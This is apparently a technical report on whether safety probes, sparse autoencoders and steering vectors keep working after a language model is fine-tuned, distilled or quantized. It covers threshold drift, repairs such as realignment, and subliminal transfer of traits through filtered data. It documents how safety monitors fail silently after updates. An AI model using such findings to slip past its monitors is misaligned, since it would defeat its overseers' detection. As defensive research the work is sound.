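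The base model also had a strong influence, particularly on the side effects of steering. In Gemma, steering towards refusal hardly changed accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. In Llama, moderate steering reduced accuracy from 35.5% to 16.5% after plain SFT, from 31.5% to 24.5% after reasoning-based training, and from 28.5% to 11.5% after ORPO. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so in the lowest-scoring cases the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

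These comparisons are better evidence of broad differences than of any particular component's role. ORPO used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000, so the training data also differed. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the component rankings in two of the Gemma versions were unstable, with correlations of only 0.39 and 0.45. Even two runs of the same checkpoint gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

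### SAEs usually transfer, but their labels may not

Training an SAE takes much more compute than training a probe, so reusing one saves more. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) replaced a middle layer's activations in a chat model with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured how much worse the model predicted text. A score of 100% means the replacement did no harm, and 0% means it did as much harm as setting the activations to zero. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model scored 98.85%, and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01%.

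This scale makes both SAEs look nearly perfect because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage. By a stricter measure, the base SAE explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE. The base SAE also used more active features per token, 126 compared with 101.

The failure was in Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE scored only 25% on the chat model, while the chat SAE scored 99%. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of the base and chat models. An auditor can compare weights before trying to reuse an SAE, but can't tell from this one failure how large a difference is too large.

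Even the successful transfers left out the exceptionally large activations, which make up under 1% of the total. In Mistral these occur mostly at the start-of-text token and at line breaks, and the base SAE reconstructed them very badly. Training that SAE further on 5 million tokens fixed most of the problem, whereas training a new one had taken 800 million. Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether people could still interpret the repaired SAE's features.

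When an SAE trained on a base model is used on a chat model, some of its loss in accuracy comes from the change in text rather than the change in model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested base SAEs on six pairs of base and chat models. On the base model, switching from pretraining text to chat conversations increased the unexplained variation by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. Training the original SAE partly on conversations might therefore help more than retraining it for each new chat model.

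Even when the reconstruction is good, a feature's label may no longer be accurate. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed, typically 13% to 17% of all tokens. Of the features active in either model at such a token, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They call this feature drift: fine-tuning keeps the old features but changes when they are active. A label based on the base model's texts could then describe the wrong contexts. The overlap is presumably higher on other tokens, since these were chosen because the activations differed.

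Drift makes it harder to track training with a fixed SAE. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one fixed SAE to every checkpoint of an RL run and records how each feature's average activation changes. As with a frozen probe, a falling average doesn't prove that training suppressed the concept. Reporting the reconstruction error at each checkpoint would help show whether the SAE fits the model less well overall.

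### Steering vectors transfer unevenly

Whether a steering vector transfers also depends on which model supplies it and which receives it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer to improve a model's mathematics, then moved the vectors between related models. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors helped as much as the receiving model's own, 0 means they had no effect, and a negative number means they did harm.

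| Vectors moved from | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors from a base model kept 55% to 94% of their value in the chat model, compared with only 28% to 38% in the other direction. Vectors transferred weakly at best between the chat and math versions, which were trained differently from the same base. Vectors from the 7-billion-parameter math model made the chat model perform worse than it did with no vectors.

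Part of the successful transfer may come from changing how the answer begins. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Related models could benefit from such an opening even if their internal representations of mathematics had changed. These results therefore don't show how well a vector for honesty or refusal would transfer.

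A vector can also work in a successor but have no effect in the model it came from. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model breaks off, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach. They ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek distillation and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

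Both vectors caused backtracking in the distilled model, and neither did in the base model. An auditor who tested the vectors only on the base model would have concluded that they had no bearing on backtracking. Ward and colleagues infer that reasoning training repurposed a direction that already existed in the base model. The base model's vector didn't track backtracking cleanly when they used it as a probe, so a direction that works well for steering a successor isn't necessarily good for monitoring it. They tested only this pair of models.

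### Distillation can copy a steering vector

A student model can also acquire a direction from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) starts from an effect that earlier researchers discovered. A teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out any reference to cats. A fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then tends to name cats as its favourite animal.

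Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction shifted the teacher's activations on average and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, but for students trained on ordinary number sequences, the similarity was only about 0.1. Returning the student's activations to their original values along the learned direction removed more than half of the new preference.

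The researchers then replaced the instruction with a steering vector added directly to the teacher. The students learned the direction of every vector tested, including random ones, but their behaviour changed recognisably only if the vector clearly affected the teacher's behaviour. A behavioural test would therefore miss some of the directions a student had learned, although comparing the student's activations before and after training could reveal them.

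The effect was weaker and less consistent when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, and the cat preference then didn't transfer at all. The effect also seems to require a closely related teacher and student, because different models use different directions for the same concept. DeepSeek's R1 is a different model from its Qwen and Llama students, so this kind of copying probably doesn't explain why Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation. A simpler explanation is that each student began with its base model's weights. Copying is a greater concern when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another, since removing every mention of a trait from the data may not keep the trait out of the student.

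## Does a probe still work after the model under it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning a model often makes an existing probe less accurate, and how much less depends heavily on what the probe detects. Even a probe that still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones can fail, because fine-tuning may push the scores of harmless prompts past the old threshold. Deployers can usually fix both problems without new labels, but the two fixes are different.

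The successors Tsatsos tested were new releases from a model's developer or from DeepSeek. Companies that deploy a model also make smaller changes, such as adding a LoRA for a particular task.

### A benchmark of routine updates

Duan tested four kinds of probe on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One detects harmful requests, another detects personal information, and a third detects high-stakes situations. The fourth separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest from safe ones with similar wording. Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers.

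Duan fitted the probes on the original models, froze them, and ran them after each of twelve updates. Five updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, which taught the model to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests, or to remove personal information from text. Three more were the same LoRAs merged into the model's weights. The last was a safety fine-tune with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits.

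Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed is one cell. The design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, and Duan completed 2,520 because three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma. In every completed cell the probe began with an AUC of at least 0.75, so there was a working detector to lose. Duan fixed two definitions of failure before the full run:

- A big drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.
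- An operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
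| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds at any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, the rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization overall and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Merging a LoRA into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the company serves the model.

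QLoRA's higher rate is harder to interpret because the table doesn't compare the two methods on the same data. Duan used QLoRA only for safety training, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training. The evidence is also narrower than the cell counts make it look, because the 720 LoRA cells come from only six fine-tuned models, three made from each original. Duan did repeat the LoRA safety training with different random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024 across the three runs.

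### Privacy probes fail most often

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught, at 1% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal (XSTest) | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

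These rates include the quantized models, where probes rarely failed. On the fine-tuned models alone, 82% to 86% of the privacy cells had a big drop, compared with 8% to 12% of the refusal cells. The exact figures depend on how the 16 big drops under quantization divide among the four monitors.

Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information, which may have changed what the privacy probe reads. But those two updates account for at most 120 of the privacy drops, and under the other five, at least about three quarters of the privacy cells still had a big drop. Duan suggests that fine details of a text, such as whether it contains personal data, may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning displaces these details more easily than a broad concept like harmfulness. The benchmark didn't test this explanation.

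A probe's starting accuracy also affects these rates, because the same proportional loss of separation lowers a weaker probe's AUC more. By the bell-curve formula in the previous section, losing a fifth of the separation lowers an AUC of 0.848 by 0.053, which counts as a big drop, but lowers an AUC of 0.993 by only 0.018. The medians in the table suggest, by this formula, that the harmfulness and high-stakes probes both kept about 88% of their separation, although their big-drop rates were 36% and 21%. By the same estimate, the privacy probes kept only about 69% and the refusal probes about 92%, so starting accuracy explains only part of the gap between those two probes' big-drop rates.

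Despite its name, the refusal monitor uses labels for whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. Its stability after safety training therefore shows only that the old probe could still recognise unsafe prompts. A probe for the model's decision to refuse might behave differently.

AUC can also understate the loss for a probe with a strict threshold. At the median, the high-stakes probes lost only 0.014 of AUC, but with the false-positive rate held at 1%, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by about 12 percentage points. Probes that read the model's answer may be more fragile than those that read the prompt. In a comparison of 12 cells, Duan found an AUC loss of 0.082 for probes that read the answer and 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

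### Evidence that the signal moved

When Duan fitted new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC across 42 cells, so the signal had mostly moved to a different direction. Reinforcement learning may do more damage. In the coding run from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

Duan also repaired the old probes without any labels, by a method called realignment. The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and finds a linear map *A* that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then reads the mapped activation:

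score = *w* · (*A* *h*_new) + *b*

If fine-tuning had only rotated every direction by 30 degrees, the map *A* would rotate them back. *A* is fitted without labels, so it can't learn which prompts are harmful and can only recover a distinction that the new activations still contain.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells with prompts that were not used to fit the map. In 105 of them, the probe hadn't lost enough accuracy to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so Duan never had to recalibrate the scores, label a few examples or retrain the probe, which all take more work. The privacy probes started with an AUC of 0.855 and lost 0.13 to 0.15 of it, and realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt with itself.

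The standard for a repair was lenient. A cell counted as repaired if realignment recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. On average, the privacy and harmfulness probes did far better than this minimum. Realignment also requires the old model, or its saved activations on prompts that the auditor still has.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many probes may want to know which ones to recheck first. Duan trained predictors to estimate each cell's change in AUC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These include the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes lay in the original activations.

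A simple lookup table, such as one that gives the average loss for the same update and layer in past tests, also predicts failure fairly well. Duan therefore compared the best predictor with the best of eight such tables on cases left out of training. The comparison used the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
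|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| A whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The predictor helped most with unfamiliar kinds of update. For an unfamiliar model, its advantage was 0.026, below the 0.05 that Duan had set in advance as meaningful, and it was trained on only two models. For an unfamiliar monitor, its advantage was barely above 0.05. That result is also weak, because there were more predictors to choose from than tables to base the choice on.

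When an auditor can recheck only 30% of the cells, choosing them by predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried. The prediction only helps decide which cells to test first, because with a correlation of about 0.7, some probes with a low predicted risk will still fail.

### A threshold can fail while the AUC holds

Shire and Kim challenged the use of AUC to decide whether a probe still works after a model is updated. They fitted probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and measured how the probes performed after 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, which makes 18 cases. In nine cases, they fitted the probe on a base model and usually tested it on the chat version of that model. In the other nine, the update was a new release of a chat model or a single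 step of post-training.

The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes failed by Duan's criteria. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cells and two of the second nine, and it fell by over 90% in one other cell. The table shows seven of the cells.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
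| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

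The first row is the case at the start of this report, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its ratio is 17.4 instead of 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.

A bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If the update raises every score by 1.3, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the false-positive rate is

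1 − Φ(2.33 − 1.3) = 1 − Φ(1.03) ≈ 15%

Suppose also that harmful prompts have a mean score of 2 and the same spread. The share of harmful prompts the probe catches rises from 37% to 83%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because all the scores shift by the same amount. These figures are close to the real ones for Mistral.

Much smaller shifts also matter at a strict threshold, because few harmless prompts lie above it and many lie just below.

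| Shift of every score, in standard deviations | False positives, 1% target | False positives, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| +0.27 | 2.0% | 8.5% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| +1.0 | 9.2% | 26% |
| +1.3 | 15% | 36% |

A shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough to double a 1% false-alarm rate. With a 5% target, the same shift increases the rate by a smaller factor but adds more false alarms. Shire and Kim also saw this at 5%, where the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells but rose about fivefold in the Mistral case, to roughly a quarter of all harmless prompts.

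Real updates also change the spread of the scores. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows by 20%, a 1% false-positive rate becomes 2.6%. The new mean and spread accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer from the second nine cells. The mean alone did so in 73%. Most of those rates had hardly changed, which makes the test easier. Among the 22 that had changed more, the figures were 77% for the mean and spread and 41% for the mean alone.

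Damage was greater in the first nine cells than in the second nine, but the kind of update may not be the cause, because the input format also differed. Shire and Kim gave every model plain text in the first group, but in the second they gave chat models the usual markers around the user's message. For OLMo-2, the step from base to SFT changed both the weights and the format. The four later post-training steps, two in OLMo-2 and two in a Llama-based model, kept the format and changed the rate by at most about a quarter. This agrees with the earlier evidence that some safety-relevant directions change little after SFT.

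General measures of similarity between the two models didn't reveal the problem either. One such measure, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same prompts in their internal representations, and equals 1 when the arrangements are identical. Between the base versions of Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the probe's false-positive rate tripled.

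### Why the two studies disagree about AUC

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA nine times. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, AUC fell by a median of about 0.009, a quarter of the median drop of 0.037 that Duan found for LoRA. They could not explain the difference.

In a third study, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) also found substantial losses. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, and ordinary probes fitted on XSTest lost 0.048 to 0.098 of AUC on average. Duan had also used XSTest with one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, and the XSTest monitor was the most stable of the four in that study. A probe's stability under one fine-tune is therefore weak evidence of its stability under another, even for the same model and dataset.

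The choice of layer could explain part of the disagreement. Duan, Bakker and Louizos pooled results from six fixed layers, including some that a deployer might never use. Shire and Kim chose the layer where the probe worked best on the original model, and found that updates reduced AUC by up to 0.106 at other layers.

The probes also differed. Shire and Kim fitted theirs on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, and tuned the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. Duan used at most 595 prompts and only the last token's activations. With a weaker penalty, the largest loss in Shire and Kim's layers rose from 0.106 to 0.157, so a probe that fits its training data too closely may degrade faster as the model is fine-tuned. Varying these choices one at a time on the same updates could test this.

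### Safety training moves the threshold more than general training

Shire and Kim varied the content and length of LoRA fine-tuning separately. They trained the same Mistral base model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on two safety datasets, for 25, 100 and 400 steps. Some conversations in one safety dataset contained prompts from the evaluation, so comparing Alpaca with the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, is cleaner.

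After 25 steps of fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on Alpaca. Averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale, the error from PKU-SafeRLHF was more than five times the error from Alpaca at every length of training. With all three datasets, the error was larger after 25 steps than after longer training, so an auditor can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless.

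Both kinds of training moved the activations of harmless prompts a long way, but almost entirely at right angles to the probe's direction. After 25 steps of training on PKU-SafeRLHF, about 4% of the movement was along that direction, towards the harmful side. For Alpaca, it was about 0.1%, towards the harmless side. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training may teach the model to treat more prompts as potentially harmful, which would raise the scores of harmless ones. Each condition had only one training run.

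### Checking a threshold without labels

The simplest check is to run the harmless prompts used to set the threshold through the fine-tuned model and count how many score above it. But with 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the expected count is only 10, and the actual count would often fall anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance alone.

Shire and Kim therefore tried an estimate that uses all the scores. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores before and after the update, assumes bell curves, and compares the shares above the threshold *T*:

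estimated change = [1 − Φ((*T* − μ_after) / σ_after)] / [1 − Φ((*T* − μ_before) / σ_before)]

For the example above, with a shift of 1.3 and no change in spread, the result is about 15. The check raises an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first nine cells. They measured the actual false-positive rates on separate harmless prompts and found that about 103 had doubled or halved.

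| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUC, by the benchmark's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUC check needs labelled prompts and still missed nearly all of the damage. The test for any change in scores detected the most damage, but it also flagged almost half of the undamaged probes, because scores can change in ways that don't affect the threshold. The estimate and the direct count performed about equally well, so the simpler count may be enough. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate detected only about a third of the few damaged layers.

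The two checks that estimate the false-positive rate do so only for the kind of harmless prompt that the deployer stored. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, more than twice as often. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 5% of these XSTest prompts before the Mistral base-to-chat update and 48% after it. Tsatsos saw a similar rise on distilled models. If a service receives many prompts like these, the stored prompts should include some.

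### Choosing a repair

Resetting the threshold is the most reliable repair when the ranking is intact. The deployer runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the first nine cells, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The reset doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral base-to-chat case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

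Realignment often failed to restore the false-positive rate. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two common methods: ridge regression, which fits a linear map with a penalty on large coefficients, and Procrustes alignment, which allows only rotations and reflections. They tested both on the first nine cells, the second nine and the nine LoRA runs. The rate ended more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 with Procrustes.

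A possible reason is that a regression tends to pull its predictions towards their average. If this narrows the spread of harmless scores by 15%, a 1% false-positive rate falls to about 0.3%, though the ranking may stay the same. Shire and Kim's comparisons of the two maps gave mixed support for this explanation, because the better map depended on the penalty used to fit the probe.

These failures are compatible with Duan's 111 repairs, which Duan judged by AUC. The AUC had hardly fallen in Shire and Kim's cells, so realignment had little to restore. If a probe no longer ranks examples well, a deployer could realign it and then reset the threshold on the realigned scores. The realigned probe needs checking, since Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which realignment sometimes made a probe worse.

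Repairs that use live traffic instead of stored harmless prompts are riskier. One such repair recomputes the averages that the probe uses to standardise its input. Those averages originally came from equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In the bell-curve example, where harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful ones on 2, the balanced set averages 1. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so recentring on it raises the average harmless score from 0 to about 1 and the false-positive rate to about 9%. With 1% of the traffic harmful, Shire and Kim measured false-positive rates of 4.7 to 9.8 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on the other.

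Another option is to adjust the threshold so that the probe flags a constant share of traffic. This works if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share constant. The probe then caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts in the same nine cells.

Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that no longer ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives an example from models that read images and text, though there the inputs changed and the model stayed the same. On a new benchmark, probes recalibrated to target a 5% false-positive rate caught 6% to 14% of hazards. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised this only to 7% to 15%, whereas probes trained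 on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%. Checking the ranking requires some labelled harmful prompts, which a deployer can save from the original evaluation.

### Probes that read relative positions

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on one model's directions. They choose a fixed set of a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and describe each prompt by how its activation compares with theirs. If *g*(*x*) is the prompt's activation and *g*(*aᵢ*) that of anchor *i*, the prompt's coordinate *i* is the angle between them:

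*rᵢ* = arccos( *g*(*x*) · *g*(*aᵢ*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*aᵢ*)‖) )

The probe takes these angles as input instead of the activation. With 300 anchors, it always receives 300 numbers, whatever the size of the model. In the main version, *g* joins the activations of all layers into one list, so nobody has to match layers between models.

In two dimensions, suppose a prompt lies at 20 degrees and two anchors lie at 0 and 90 degrees. The prompt's coordinates are its angles from the anchors, 20 and 70 degrees. If fine-tuning rotates everything by 30 degrees, including the anchors, these coordinates stay the same, but the input to an ordinary probe would rotate by the full 30 degrees.

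The anchored probes held up better after refusal training. The table gives the change in AUC, in hundredths, after fine-tuning on 512 examples. In these tests, the main version read six layers together. The other two kinds of probe read one layer at a time, and their figures are averages over the six layers.

| Model and update | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, one layer |
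|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |

Cancelling a shared rotation can't be the main reason for this success. In these tests the anchors kept their activations from the old model, so the coordinates in the example above would have changed from 20 and 70 to 50 and 40. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors with the updated model, the six-layer probes did no better overall and sometimes did worse. For Qwen2.5-3B with LoRA, recomputing the anchors increased the loss from 3.6 to 6.5.

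Reading several layers together seems to matter more than anchoring. On Qwen2.5-7B, anchored probes that read a single layer lost more than ordinary ones. The comparison didn't include an ordinary probe that read all six layers together, which might also do well. On Qwen2.5-3B, using the cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself raised the losses from about 0.03–0.04 to 0.06–0.08.

More importantly, anchored probes can move between models with unrelated training histories. Ordinary probes scored no better than chance on the trivia tasks when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Anchored probes transferred well. To use one on a new model, a deployer only has to run the anchor texts through that model, without any labels.

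For a safety task, the probes predicted whether a separate safety model would label an exchange unsafe. Bakker and Louizos chose the probe to transfer by testing candidates on models other than the target. On one dataset, the transferred probes had an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for anchored probes fitted on the target. On another, the figures were 0.836 and 0.875. A deployer who transferred a probe would therefore lose some accuracy but avoid labelling new data.

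A probe can also fail badly on another model even when that model contains the information the probe is meant to detect. Probes fitted on other models to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe fitted on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.787. The cause is unclear, because GPT-OSS-20B differs from the other models both in its training and in sending each token through only some of its weights. Safety probes also transferred poorly to it, with AUCs of 0.575 and 0.669.

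Bakker and Louizos measured AUC and the share of cases caught at a fixed false-positive rate. Neither measure shows whether a threshold chosen on the old model would still flag the intended share of harmless prompts on the new one, so a deployer who uses anchored probes would still have to check the threshold after each update.

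## Does quantization change what the tools report?

The directions that probes and steering vectors use usually change very little under quantization, especially at 8 bits. At 4 bits, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps can change a lot, depending on the model and the rounding method. An auditor also has to test the quantized model's behavior, because a model can refuse far fewer harmful requests even though its refusal direction has hardly changed.

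### How rounding works

Developers quantize models to save memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight has to move to one of 16 levels. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces the levels evenly. In the version that Duan (2026) used in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, all the weights that feed one output of a layer share a step size:

*s* = largest absolute weight / 7

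The 7 is there because a signed 4-bit integer runs from −8 to 7. The program divides each weight by *s*, rounds the result and stores the integer. To use the weight, it multiplies the integer by *s* again. If the largest of five weights is 0.70, the step is 0.1:

| Original weight | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
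| 0.18 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| −0.53 | −5 | −0.50 | +0.03 |

With 8 bits the integers run up to 127, so the step shrinks to about 0.0055 and the largest possible error falls from 0.05 to under 0.003. One very large weight increases the rounding errors for all the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the step with 4 bits would be 1.0 and three of the other four weights would round to zero. Many methods limit these errors by giving each small group of weights, often 64, its own step.

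Other 4-bit methods choose the levels or the rounding more carefully. NF4 places its 16 levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. GPTQ and AWQ run sample text through the model and use the results to reduce the effect of rounding on each layer's output.

Some quantization methods round the activations as well as the weights. Makarov (2026) explains in *One Vector or Many?* that LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, does most of its multiplication with 8-bit activations, while NF4 compresses only the weights. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) found that in search models, 8-bit activations added about as much error as 4-bit weights, and much more than 8-bit weights. An auditor should therefore record the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

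### Why a direction can survive rounding

If *W* is a layer's original weights, *E* the rounding errors and *x* the input, the quantized layer computes

(*W* + *E*)*x* = *Wx* + *Ex*

The disturbance is *Ex*. If all five inputs in the example above are 1, rounding changes the output from 0.07 to 0.10. The disturbance is 0.03, although the sizes of the errors add up to 0.11, because some errors cancel.

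A linear probe picks up only a small part of the disturbance because it reads one direction. Suppose the disturbance is 10% as long as the activation and points in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Its typical component along the probe's direction is then 10% divided by √4096, or about 0.16% of the activation's length. Steering vectors are further protected because they are differences between two averages, so any disturbance common to both sets of prompts cancels.

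In a real model, the same rounding errors act on every prompt, so they aren't random. If the fourth input in the example is −1 instead of 1, all the errors push the output the same way and the disturbance is 0.11. The argument makes it plausible that a direction survives quantization, but someone still has to measure whether it does.

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) computed steering vectors separately at each precision in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The vectors from 8-bit models had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the full-precision vectors, and those from NF4 models had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. The lowest value is a rotation of only 19 degrees, close to the smallest rotations that Tsatsos found between base and chat models. These results fit the earlier benchmark of model updates, in which frozen probes lost little accuracy under quantization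 alone and much more under QLoRA, which also fine-tunes the model.

SAE features are more fragile. Duan ran the same text through the original and quantized versions of Gemma-2-2B, applied the same frozen SAE to both, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two versions correlated above 0.9. The share of features that survived was 99% at 8 bits, 51% at 6 bits, and 12% at 4 bits. Features with higher peak activity survived more often. At 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter.

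The 4-bit test is harsh because round-to-nearest also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 46%. More careful 4-bit methods may preserve more features. But good perplexity doesn't guarantee that the features survive. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, yet 19% of the features fell below the cut-off.

### Steering a quantized model

Makarov tested whether steering still reduces toxic text after quantization in two small base models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. The simplest method uses one vector, the average activation on non-toxic comments minus the average on toxic ones. The other methods can move the activations of different tokens in different directions. They cluster the toxic and non-toxic activations, pair the clusters, and compute the displacement from each toxic cluster to its non-toxic partners. They then shift each token's activation by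 a weighted mixture of these displacements.

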